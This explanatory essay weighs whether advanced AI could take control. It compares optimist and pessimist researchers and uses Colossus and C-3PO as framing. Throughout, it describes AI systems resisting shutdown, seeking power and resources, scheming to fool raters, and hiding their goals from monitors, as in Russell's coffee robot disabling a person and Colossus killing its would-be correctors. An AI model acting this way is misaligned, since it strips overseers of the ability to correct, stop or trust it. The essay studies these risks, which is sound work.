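# Will advanced AI be like C-3PO or like Colossus? The case that AI takeover is unlikely, and its critics

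## The two fictional machines and the question they stand for

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against human wishes, and people cannot take it back. Novelists and film-makers have imagined this for decades, and AI researchers, philosophers and the heads of AI companies now argue about whether it could happen. Some expect advanced AI to stay a capable servant with no wish for power. Others expect that a capable enough system could take control from its makers. C-3PO, the fretful interpreter robot of *Star Wars*, stands for the first expectation, and Colossus, the defence computer of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, stands for the second. Neither machine is evidence for anything, since a screenwriter can give a machine whatever character the story needs, but the two stories show the assumptions that each side has to defend.

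### Colossus

The British writer D. F. Jones published his novel *Colossus* in 1966, and Joseph Sargent's film of it reached cinemas in 1970. In both, the scientist Charles Forbin designs a computer to take command of the American nuclear arsenal. The government wants a machine because it will not panic or lose its temper, and it wants the machine out of reach so that no enemy can disable it. Forbin's team therefore shuts Colossus inside the Rocky Mountains and leaves no way for anyone, themselves included, to switch it off. Kirkus Reviews quoted the novel's line "No human being can touch Colossus" in its review. In *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), the AI researcher David Pynadath attributes this design to the machine's funding. Colossus came out of a defence programme whose designers shut everyone out because they worried about Soviet interference, whereas HAL 9000, the ship's computer in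 *2001: A Space Odyssey*, came out of a space programme, and an astronaut could shut down its higher functions.

Once running, Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian. The machines ask to be linked, and the governments agree. Within hours they are exchanging mathematics that no human can follow, and the governments cut the line. Each machine then fires a missile at the other side's country. The governments restore the link, but in the film one missile still destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. Forbin's colleagues later try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, and it has the programmers responsible executed. They also try to replace the missiles' triggers with fakes under cover of maintenance. Colossus knows about the swap but lets it continue, then detonates two of the missiles, killing thousands. In a worldwide broadcast, it announces that it has prevented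 war, as its makers wanted, and that people may choose between peace under its rule and death.

Accounts differ on why Colossus takes control. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* says the computer develops "ambitions of its own", as if ambition appears once a mind is large enough. Cynthia C. Scott, reviewing the film for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, argues that because people start wars, a machine that has to guarantee peace has to be able to control people. On her reading, the drive to rule follows from the job the computer already had. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* agrees and lists what the machine does to serve its goal. It improves its reasoning and hardware, tightens its hold over humans by killing some of them, and seeks control of resources such as weapons. The analysis classes these as examples of instrumental convergence, the claim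 that very different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means.

Scott's reading is much more useful than the other for thinking about real systems. It requires only a goal, a system that pursues the goal without limit, and the means to act, without any pride, hatred or moment of awakening. It also makes the worry open to debate, because we can ask whether real goals have this consequence and whether real systems pursue goals in this way.

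The film is less helpful on how a machine would gain its power. Colossus has a superior intellect, but Pynadath observes that, with control of the world's missiles, it could have managed with one crude rule: bomb anyone who refuses a demand. Sci-fi Interfaces similarly complains that characters keep describing the computer as brilliant while the film seldom shows it. Colossus rules the world mainly because a government gave it the weapons and sealed it off from human interference. Anyone who fears a takeover by a system that starts without weapons also has to explain how it would gain power.

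### C-3PO

C-3PO is a protocol droid, a robot built for etiquette and translation who is fluent in over six million forms of communication. People own him. Scavengers sell him to a farmer in the first film, and in *Return of the Jedi* his master gives him to the crime lord Jabba. In the script extract *C3PO in the Boiler Room*, the robot in charge of Jabba's droids asks what languages he speaks, mentions that Jabba disintegrated the last interpreter, and orders a guard to fit him with a restraining bolt. According to Lucasfilm's *Restraining Bolt*, this is a small cylinder that limits a droid to the behaviour its owner wants. A handheld "caller" used with the bolt makes the droid stop what it is doing and report to its master. C-3PO protests and worries aloud, but he obeys.

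C-3PO's character and his restraining bolt each help keep him harmless. He longs for peaceful times and shows no interest in running anything, so he is just as harmless in the long stretches of the story when he does not wear the bolt. An ambitious droid would need it. Similarly, people who hope for safe AI may trust that the systems will have no bad aims, or that controls will hold whatever the aims are. Evidence for one of these beliefs is not evidence for the other.

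Both machines are powerful. C-3PO's command of six million languages is vastly superhuman, but his ability is confined to one field and gives him no ambition. Colossus has broad ability, an open-ended mission and the freedom to act on it. Together they raise the question of whether the great, broad ability that AI companies are trying to build will bring with it a disposition to take control.

### What a takeover would need

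An AI takeover requires four conditions at once. The system must have the *ability* to win control and keep it. It must have a *motive*, meaning only that something it pursues favours taking control. It needs an *opportunity*, which means access to the computers, money, weapons or people it would use to exert control. And people must *fail to stop it*, because they notice too late or have no means of acting when they do notice. Forbin's team and their government give Colossus the opportunity and most of the ability on the first day, with no way to switch it off, and its mission provides the motive. C-3PO has no motive and, outside of language, not much ability.

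A sceptic need deny only one of the four. Someone may believe that future AI will be brilliant and connected to everything, and still dismiss takeover because such a system will want nothing for itself. Someone else may expect AI systems with dangerous aims and hold that soldiers and power stations will stay in human hands regardless. These two sceptics agree on very little, and an argument that defeats the first leaves the second untouched. The person who predicts a takeover has to make good all four claims. With A, M, O and F for the conditions in the order above, the probability is a product:

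P(takeover) = P(A) × P(M | A) × P(O | A, M) × P(F | A, M, O)

The bar means "given that", so each factor assumes that the earlier conditions hold. To illustrate with invented numbers, if every factor were one half, the product would be about 6 per cent. But a very able system can create its own openings and outwit the people watching it, so if the first condition holds, the last two are more likely. If those two were 0.9 and the others stayed at one half, the product would be about 20 per cent. The formula also describes a single system, and the world will contain many, from many developers, over many years. A sceptic who relies on people catching the problem therefore needs them to catch it every time, and one who relies on the absence of motive needs every sufficiently able system to lack it, including those that careless people build.

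*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. It is a wider term than takeover, and it can be temporary. If a program runs away and engineers shut it down after two days, that is a loss of control but not a takeover. In the film, loss of control comes before the takeover, and the humans bring it about on purpose. They lose the power to correct Colossus when they switch it on, while it is still doing exactly what they hoped.

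*Misalignment* is a gap between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Colossus is misaligned even though it carries out its instruction, because Forbin wanted peace among free people and the instruction covered only peace. *Power-seeking* means acquiring resources, access or influence, or avoiding shutdown, because these help with other goals. A system can therefore seek power without valuing it for its own sake. *Corrigibility* is a system's readiness to let people correct it, change its goals or shut it down. C-3PO is corrigible, though he grumbles, while Colossus treats every attempt at correction as sabotage.

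The remaining pair of terms is tool and agent. *Tool AI*, such as a translation program, answers or carries out bounded requests and pursues no aims of its own between them. An *agent* chooses its own steps towards a goal over time and acts on the world as it goes. C-3PO represents the hopeful view, but he is an agent, since he walks about, makes plans and runs away from danger. The hopeful view therefore has two versions. AI either remains a tool, in which case the issue of its character never arises, or becomes an agent with a servant's temperament.

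### How a current model is made

Developers shape a current AI model's behaviour through stages of training, then test the model to find out how it behaves. They do not write a mission into it the way Forbin did with Colossus.

The developers first train a model to predict text. They gather an enormous body of text and break it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A training program then shifts the values slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, it reduces −log *p*(next token | preceding text), which is smaller when the model gives that token a higher probability. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning,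 because all of these help with prediction. The resulting model continues text, which is different from helping anyone, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions.

In the next stage, developers first train the model on examples of good answers. People, or other models that follow written guidelines, then compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The assistant's courtesy, offers of help and refusals come largely from this stage, as does any resemblance to C-3PO.

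The model then practices on tasks through a trial-and-error method called reinforcement learning. It attempts a mathematical problem or a programming job many times, a program checks which attempts succeeded, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can verify an answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a new research direction.

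Every stage of training rewards behaviour, and different dispositions can produce the same behaviour. A model that tends to tell the truth and one that tends to say what its raters will approve of score identically wherever the raters cannot tell the difference. This is how misalignment could arise without anybody intending it, and why the two camps can disagree about what the same well-behaved model would do with more power.

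A trained model on its own only produces text. The software around it makes it an agent by giving it a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next command based on that result. This repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or a limit stops it. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) contrasts a chatbot that explains how to book a flight with an agent that searches for flights, compares them, fills in the passenger's details and completes the booking once the customer approves. The same model can do both, so whether it is a tool or an agent depends partly on how someone sets it up, and a customer can change that setup in an afternoon.

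### What agents can do at the end of 2026

The newest models came out in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google completed its Gemini 4 range, all within ten days (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Such models can now typically operate a computer. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) describes the earlier GPT-6 Astra, launched in September, as working across browsers, spreadsheets, websites and desktop programs much as a person does, without a purpose-built connection to each one. Anthropic, which sells Fable 5.2, reports that it scores 89.3 per cent on OSWorld 2.1, a test of this kind of work.

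The best-known independent measure is the "50% time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds on a task that takes a person two hours, however long the model itself takes. Newsroom America reports that the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months on METR's original chart. The doublings may not be equally hard, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the figures for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

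METR updated the chart on 20 November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models did markedly worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

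OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses company records to estimate how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October; for those of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Rates varied widely by type of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring a training run to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures like these show that benchmarks badly overstate what agents manage in real work, and that the gap is widening. He is probably right about the overstatement. Tasks that software can mark suit both benchmarks and reinforcement learning, so tests tend to sample the work that training has improved most. Still, the OpenAI rates he favours at least doubled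 in seven months.

These agents are also used to build further AI, which directly affects how fast ability will grow. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November, some months after a series of hacking incidents involving autonomous agents. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself. Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that AI makes them around twelve times as productive, though that number comes from informal polls and interviews. Human researchers still control the work and use the models largely as assistants, but METR saw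 some signs that contributions made with no human help will matter more soon.

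## The case that advanced AI will have no wish for power

METR's and OpenAI's figures measure ability, which is only one of the four conditions for a takeover. Many researchers expect ability to keep growing but still think a takeover is unlikely. They give three separate arguments, based on where animals got their drive for power, how developers train a model, and how businesses and governments adopt new technology.

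### Intelligence without instincts

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the argument from natural selection in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal has to come from something other than intelligence. In animals it came from evolution, which favoured creatures that struggled to stay alive and built that urge into even the simplest nervous systems. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others, which is why people readily associate it with ambition. Because AI systems have no such ancestry, LeCun and Zador conclude that a machine can be intelligent without any instinct to protect itself, and that it will serve whatever goals people set for it.

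LeCun and Zador support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males compete for dominance. LeCun and Zador suggest that the urge to dominate is more closely tied to testosterone than to intelligence. These are loose observations, but a few counterexamples are enough to refute the idea that intelligence always brings an urge to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made much the same argument.

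Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, writes in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* (2018) that AI systems have "no will of their own". A route planner can search for the shortest way to the airport in many different ways, but its goal stays the same however good it gets at searching. It discards any route that makes no progress towards that goal. People can then check the result and whether the program kept to constraints such as traffic law.

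People who fear a takeover also accept the first premise. They call it the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. LeCun and Zador are reassured that a brilliant machine need not want to rule, while pessimists worry that it also need not care about people.

The main objection is that a system can have a reason to survive without having fear, hormones or a survival instinct. One of Domingos's own examples illustrates this. He warns readers to think twice before telling a self-driving car to reach the airport on time "at all costs", because it might obey too literally. A car that understood its situation well would also have a reason to stop its passenger from switching it off, since being off would make it late. This is an example of instrumental convergence.

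In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the conditions under which an AI would cause disaster. It would have to want some outcome in the world very strongly, that desire would have to outweigh any habits of obedience, and the AI would have to be capable enough to act on it. Byrnes expects somebody to build such a system even if AIs don't turn out this way by default. A company that wants better solar cells, or a government that wants to win a war, may decide that the best way to succeed is to build an AI that wants the same thing. Other people may think it unethical to build only servants, or may be curious to see what happens.

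LeCun, Zador and Domingos can reply that whoever sets the goal can also set limits. LeCun and Zador mention Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, and Domingos uses the example of traffic rules. An AI's reason to resist shutdown may also be weaker than it looks. According to AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thought it a great exaggeration to call catastrophe the default outcome.

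This reply is reasonable, but it no longer rests on natural selection. It depends on whether engineers can give a system limits that it will keep. Domingos was writing about goals that people program, whereas developers of current language models only reward behaviour. Reinforcement learning resembles selection in one respect, because it strengthens whatever led to success. If a model succeeds more often on long tasks when it works around interruptions, training could strengthen that habit without any evolutionary history. LeCun and Zador have a good case against a machine with an innate desire for power, but a much weaker one against a machine that learns to seek power or seeks it because it helps with its job.

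### Control through training

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, argue that engineers can set such limits. In their essay "AI is easy to control", the subject of Byrnes's critique, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. They begin by arguing that developers have more control over a model than anyone has over another person, since a developer can read and change every value in the network and decide everything it sees. In a comment on Byrnes's critique, Belrose lists further controls, none of which psychologists have over their subjects. Developers can cut a model's reasoning short, make it explain itself in human language or return it to an earlier state. They can also wipe its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like, so the model cannot adapt to the experimenters.

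Developers also reward a model by having the training program change its network directly, whereas a parent who rewards a child has to hope that the child learns the right lesson. The researcher Sam Marks, who is more worried than Belrose and Pope, agrees that this probably makes it harder for thinking that doesn't help the model score well to persist in the network. A secret ambition that didn't improve the score would be an example. Marks also agrees that a model should have little difficulty imitating human value judgements, including people's uncertainty about them. Language models are first trained on human writing, which is full of such judgements.

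Belrose and Pope extend the argument to systems that surpass people. They argue that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, and they see no obvious point at which this has to stop. Pope has also argued against the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to new fields while its values fail to keep up. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that his essay on the subject won a $50,000 first prize in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

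Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objects in the same discussion that the step from one generation to the next works only if each generation makes the next one share its aims to a fairly high degree. If people and their AI assistants can only watch the next generation and limit the damage it can do, the new systems might behave well only until they were doing work too difficult for people to check. Byrnes objects that the case fits today's language models but might not fit an AI that keeps learning throughout its working life, since the AI would have changed after any test. Belrose denies that her argument depends on language models. She says developers can include the continued learning in their experiments and see what it does.

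### Which goal did training instil?

Marks's more basic worry, which also applies to today's models, is that training may reward two different dispositions equally. In his example, raters press a thumbs-up button exactly when an answer makes them happy, so a model could come to care about the button instead of the person. He also worries that training will favour models that are good at fooling their raters.

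Experiments on small game-playing programs show how training can instil the wrong goal. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini collect several in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). Langosco and colleagues trained a program to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a setting with few chests and many keys, it went after the keys as well as the chests. In another game, they trained programs to find cheese in a maze, but the programs learned to head for the top right corner, where the cheese had been. The mistake persisted even when the researchers put the cheese elsewhere in some of the training mazes.

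The experiment with keys is particularly awkward for the optimists. Training rewarded the program for opening chests, and keys were a reliable means of doing that, so it came to pursue keys for their own sake. Power is also a reliable means to many goals, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who are optimists themselves, accept that an agent trained this way might come to value power in itself.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has offered a counting argument for expecting training to produce "schemers", models that behave well in training only because this serves some ulterior aim. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all such goals would give it a reason to score well for now, but a model with no ulterior aim needs fairly specific goals to score equally well. There are therefore many more possible schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

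Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) with a parody about arithmetic. In their example, a network learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways to assign an answer to every pair. Training on 992 problems fixes only 992 of those answers, and almost all the assignments that fit them give nonsense everywhere else. By Carlsmith's reasoning the network should learn nonsense, yet real networks do learn to add.

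Networks are able to represent the nonsense. A team under the computer scientist Tom Goldstein deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. These bad networks lay close to a good one that scored 98.5 per cent on new data, and ordinary training still found the good one. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can learn nothing from counting possible outcomes until we know how training selects among them.

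They also doubt that a model has a goal hidden behind its behaviour. On their view, a goal is a label people give to a pattern of behaviour, and a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goal in every sense that matters. Even a system with an explicit objective may not pursue it ruthlessly. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes operation plans and a second program picks the one least likely to end in a malpractice suit. If the planner searched through an enormous number of plans, they would expect it to find an odd one that fools the second program, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, rather than one that blackmails the hospital into cancelling all surgery. The planner would be useless, but it would not be seeking power over the hospital.

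The parody defeats the counting argument, but it does not show that training gives a model the right goal. The new addition problems were like the ones the network trained on. A real opportunity to take control of something important is unlike anything a developer can safely put into training, and the maze programs went wrong after a much smaller change. Belrose and Pope themselves list as an open question which of a model's patterns of behaviour will prevail in unfamiliar situations.

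*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* warns that an advanced AI will easily work out what people wanted, but may care about things that matched those wants only during training. Similarly, humans invented birth control although evolution had shaped them to reproduce. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects to the use of evolution in such arguments because it is an analogy and makes no testable prediction. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the mazes and keys, which are experiments. Their weakness is that the programs were tiny and had never read human writing, so they lacked the common sense to guess what their trainers meant.

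### Agents with goals in plain words

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think common sense would keep advanced AI from wanting power. They propose building it as "language agents", in which a language model does the reasoning. The surrounding software stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. The agent observes its surroundings, writes a summary into its memory, and prompts the model for a plan based on the stored sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues populated with such agents in 2023. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day canvassing, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

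A language agent should avoid the mistakes of older programs. In one experiment, researchers wanted a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. With a language agent, they could have written "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model would have interpreted this as stacking the bricks, not flipping them. It would also recognize that spare keys are useless once every chest is open. Because its plans are in English, a person or a simpler AI could read them and stop an agent that planned to seize power.

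To show how much this could matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of catastrophe once AI reaches general human-level ability. His estimate is also a product of four conditional probabilities. They recalculate it twice with lower values for the first three, reducing them by a lot in the first calculation and by less in the second.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Smaller reduction |
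|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that perform as well | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that set off power-seeking | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

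In the third column the risk falls 200-fold, because they divide the first and third steps by ten and the second by two. They offer these figures as illustrations and say that precise probabilities are hard to assign. The reductions also depend on the same assumption, that the agent's written goals and plans reflect what drives it. If that assumption is wrong, the agent is harder to make safe and harder to catch, and most of the improvement disappears.

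Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future in which the language model inside the agent secretly serves its own ends while planning a Valentine's Day party. They think this is unlikely, because nobody tells the model that its answers are steering an agent, and because it could pursue a long plan only by writing it into a memory that people can read. Developers could also have an older, trusted model check each plan.

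The first of these reasons is weaker now, because today's agent software gives a model every indication that its words will lead to actions. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models on agent work, which brings back the problem of rewarding the wrong thing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini foresaw some of this. They warned that, on tasks that call for know-how, language agents might do worse than systems trained by reinforcement learning, which would give developers a reason to invest in those systems. In practice developers combined the two. Byrnes had warned in 2023 against this habit of judging language models safe, adding open-ended reinforcement learning to make them stronger, and forgetting to ask whether the old reasons for confidence still applied.

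Readable plans remain an advantage over a machine like Colossus, whose exchanges with Guardian no human could follow, but only as long as the plans are honest and developers keep them readable. Readers of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, also asked whether agents that write everything out would be too slow to compete. Another critic, Yum, argues that AI that reliably does as it is told will also do as criminals tell it. Kirk-Giannini has since replied that the original claim covered only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI, not deliberate misuse.

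### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put little faith in training a model to have good aims. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people will keep control of AI as they have kept control of other powerful inventions. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They also accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

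Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a distinction between capability and power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They describe the feared loss of control as having two steps. First, AI systems become more capable and so gain power. Then people can no longer control them. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can block the first step, so they try to make sure that powerful systems have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to keep capable systems from gaining that much power, without relying on the systems' aims.

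They expect to have time to do this. A new AI method has to become a product, and people then have to reorganise their work around it. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years to do much for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but then missed two thirds of cases. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in testing but didn't help predict new cases.

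Narayanan and Kapoor also expect buyers to favour systems that stay under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Their case study is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, with its notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulators could revoke licences, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped determine how each company fared.

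Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls that come largely from older branches of engineering. Companies can audit a system before they use it, monitor it as it runs, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a limit. They can also limit its access to what its task requires and make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because either the person would start approving actions without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

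AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both main premises, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. AI companies are a strong counterexample to the premise of slow spread. They use their newest models in their own research immediately, with no outside buyer to satisfy, and METR has already found AI speeding up that research at Anthropic. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that although a technology's effects may arrive gradually at first, it does not follow that the technology will keep resembling earlier ones.

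Narayanan and Kapoor also make large concessions. They leave military AI, which would include Colossus, out of their analysis. They acknowledge that a company might be powerful enough to cause a disaster before the market could punish it. They expect a constant temptation to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish with less human oversight, although they think the added risk will deter companies. They also describe what they consider the median outcome without giving probabilities, so someone who puts the chance of takeover at 10 per cent could agree with them about the median.

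Their position has stayed much the same since. In September 2025 they added a note to *AI as Normal Technology* announcing a companion guide, and they are expanding the essay into a book. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* responds to a critic who accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far but considers its cyber and biological risks different in kind. It favors resilience, meaning better preparation to absorb attacks and accidents, over restrictions on what companies may release, but concedes that governments have been reluctant to fund such preparation. Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026) advertised a public conversation about the thesis between Kapoor and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier.

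### If two of the arguments fail

The argument from natural selection is not enough on its own. If training cannot reliably set a system's aims, a system with no survival instinct could still seek power, either as a means to other ends or because it learned to do so in training.

The argument from training does not depend on the claim about natural selection, because if developers could remove a bad drive, its origin would not matter. It depends more on companies and regulators being careful. Byrnes grants, for the sake of argument, that there is an easy technical way to control AI, but he remains pessimistic because some people will not use it.

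Only Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would survive if an AI system did want power, because it does not depend on AI having good aims. Limits on the system's access and a means of shutting it down would still constrain it. The argument would then be that people can deny power to a system that wants it, not that AI will have no wish for power. It would hold only while those people, with AI tools of their own, could match the system they were controlling. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to manage this, and say that the control problem is much more tractable if that expectation is right.

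## The case that advanced AI could take control

People who think a takeover could happen argue that AI could have the motive LeCun, Zador and Domingos expect it to lack, because almost any goal gives a sufficiently able system a reason to gain power. They add that developers may fail to give the system the goal they meant, and that it may hide this from them. It could seek power and deceive its developers without being conscious or wishing anyone harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has worked on these questions for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* compares humanity to crabgrass on a construction site, a plant the builders never think about.

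### Intelligence does not settle the goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for good plans works the same way whatever the plans are for, so he pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point. A brilliant agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or only about calculating more decimal places of pi. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a goal this simple than one with human values. He allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

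Bostrom argues that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp moral truths. He is replying to the many people who expect that a mind much wiser than ours would see that counting sand is pointless, or that killing people is wrong, and would act accordingly. He does not deny that there are moral truths, or even that anyone who fully grasped them would have to obey them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

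A better objection is that the thesis proves very little. Bostrom says in a footnote that it is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal might still be hard in practice. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that his later book also supposes only that someone *could* program a machine with fixed, overriding goals. A reply to MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, on Econlib (2016) argues that AI being "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature is, including humans. To worry, we would need to believe that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerous, which the reply finds plausible.

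This objection is correct, and people who fear a takeover can accept it. The thesis removes one reason for reassurance, the hope that good aims will come with intelligence, but it doesn't establish which aims a real system will have.

### Why most goals favour survival and resources

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro chose a chess-playing robot as his example because it sounds harmless. Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, the robot will resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for people's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he reduced each part of the reasoning to a sentence his nine-year-old nephew could follow. He reasoned that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. It should also try to get more resources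 if they would improve its play, and resist any change of goal that would mean less chess. For similar reasons, it should copy itself and improve its own algorithms.

The same is true if we replace chess with almost any other simple goal. Goals such as turning yourself off are exceptions, but Omohundro considers them perverse and irrelevant to most real systems. When critics told him that the logic holds only for evolved creatures, he replied that it also holds for companies, committees and anything else trying to accomplish something.

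Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they will be present unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading, because people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do it. An AI might likewise protect itself only because doing so serves its other goals. His own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For software, he thinks keeping its goals may matter more than survival, since a program with many copies loses little when one of them stops. He also thinks an agent that faces equally strong rivals, or has no easy way to turn raw materials into something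 useful, may often find that expansion isn't worthwhile.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a robot built to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He defended the example on Facebook after Scientific American published LeCun and Zador's essay. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and somebody will switch it off on the way with probability *p*. Its expected score is then 1 − *p*. If it can press a button that disables that person, doing so raises its expected score to 1. It will therefore press the button however small *p* is, even though its program contains, in Russell's words, "no hatred, no desire for power".

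LeCun answered that the robot's interest in survival ends once the coffee arrives, and that only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would leave out a safeguard. In the sum above, if the robot loses *c* points for disabling a person, it leaves the button alone whenever *c* is greater than *p*. He compared the worry to fearing that someone will build cars without brakes. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they would retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could protect itself more gently, for instance by putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to prevent.

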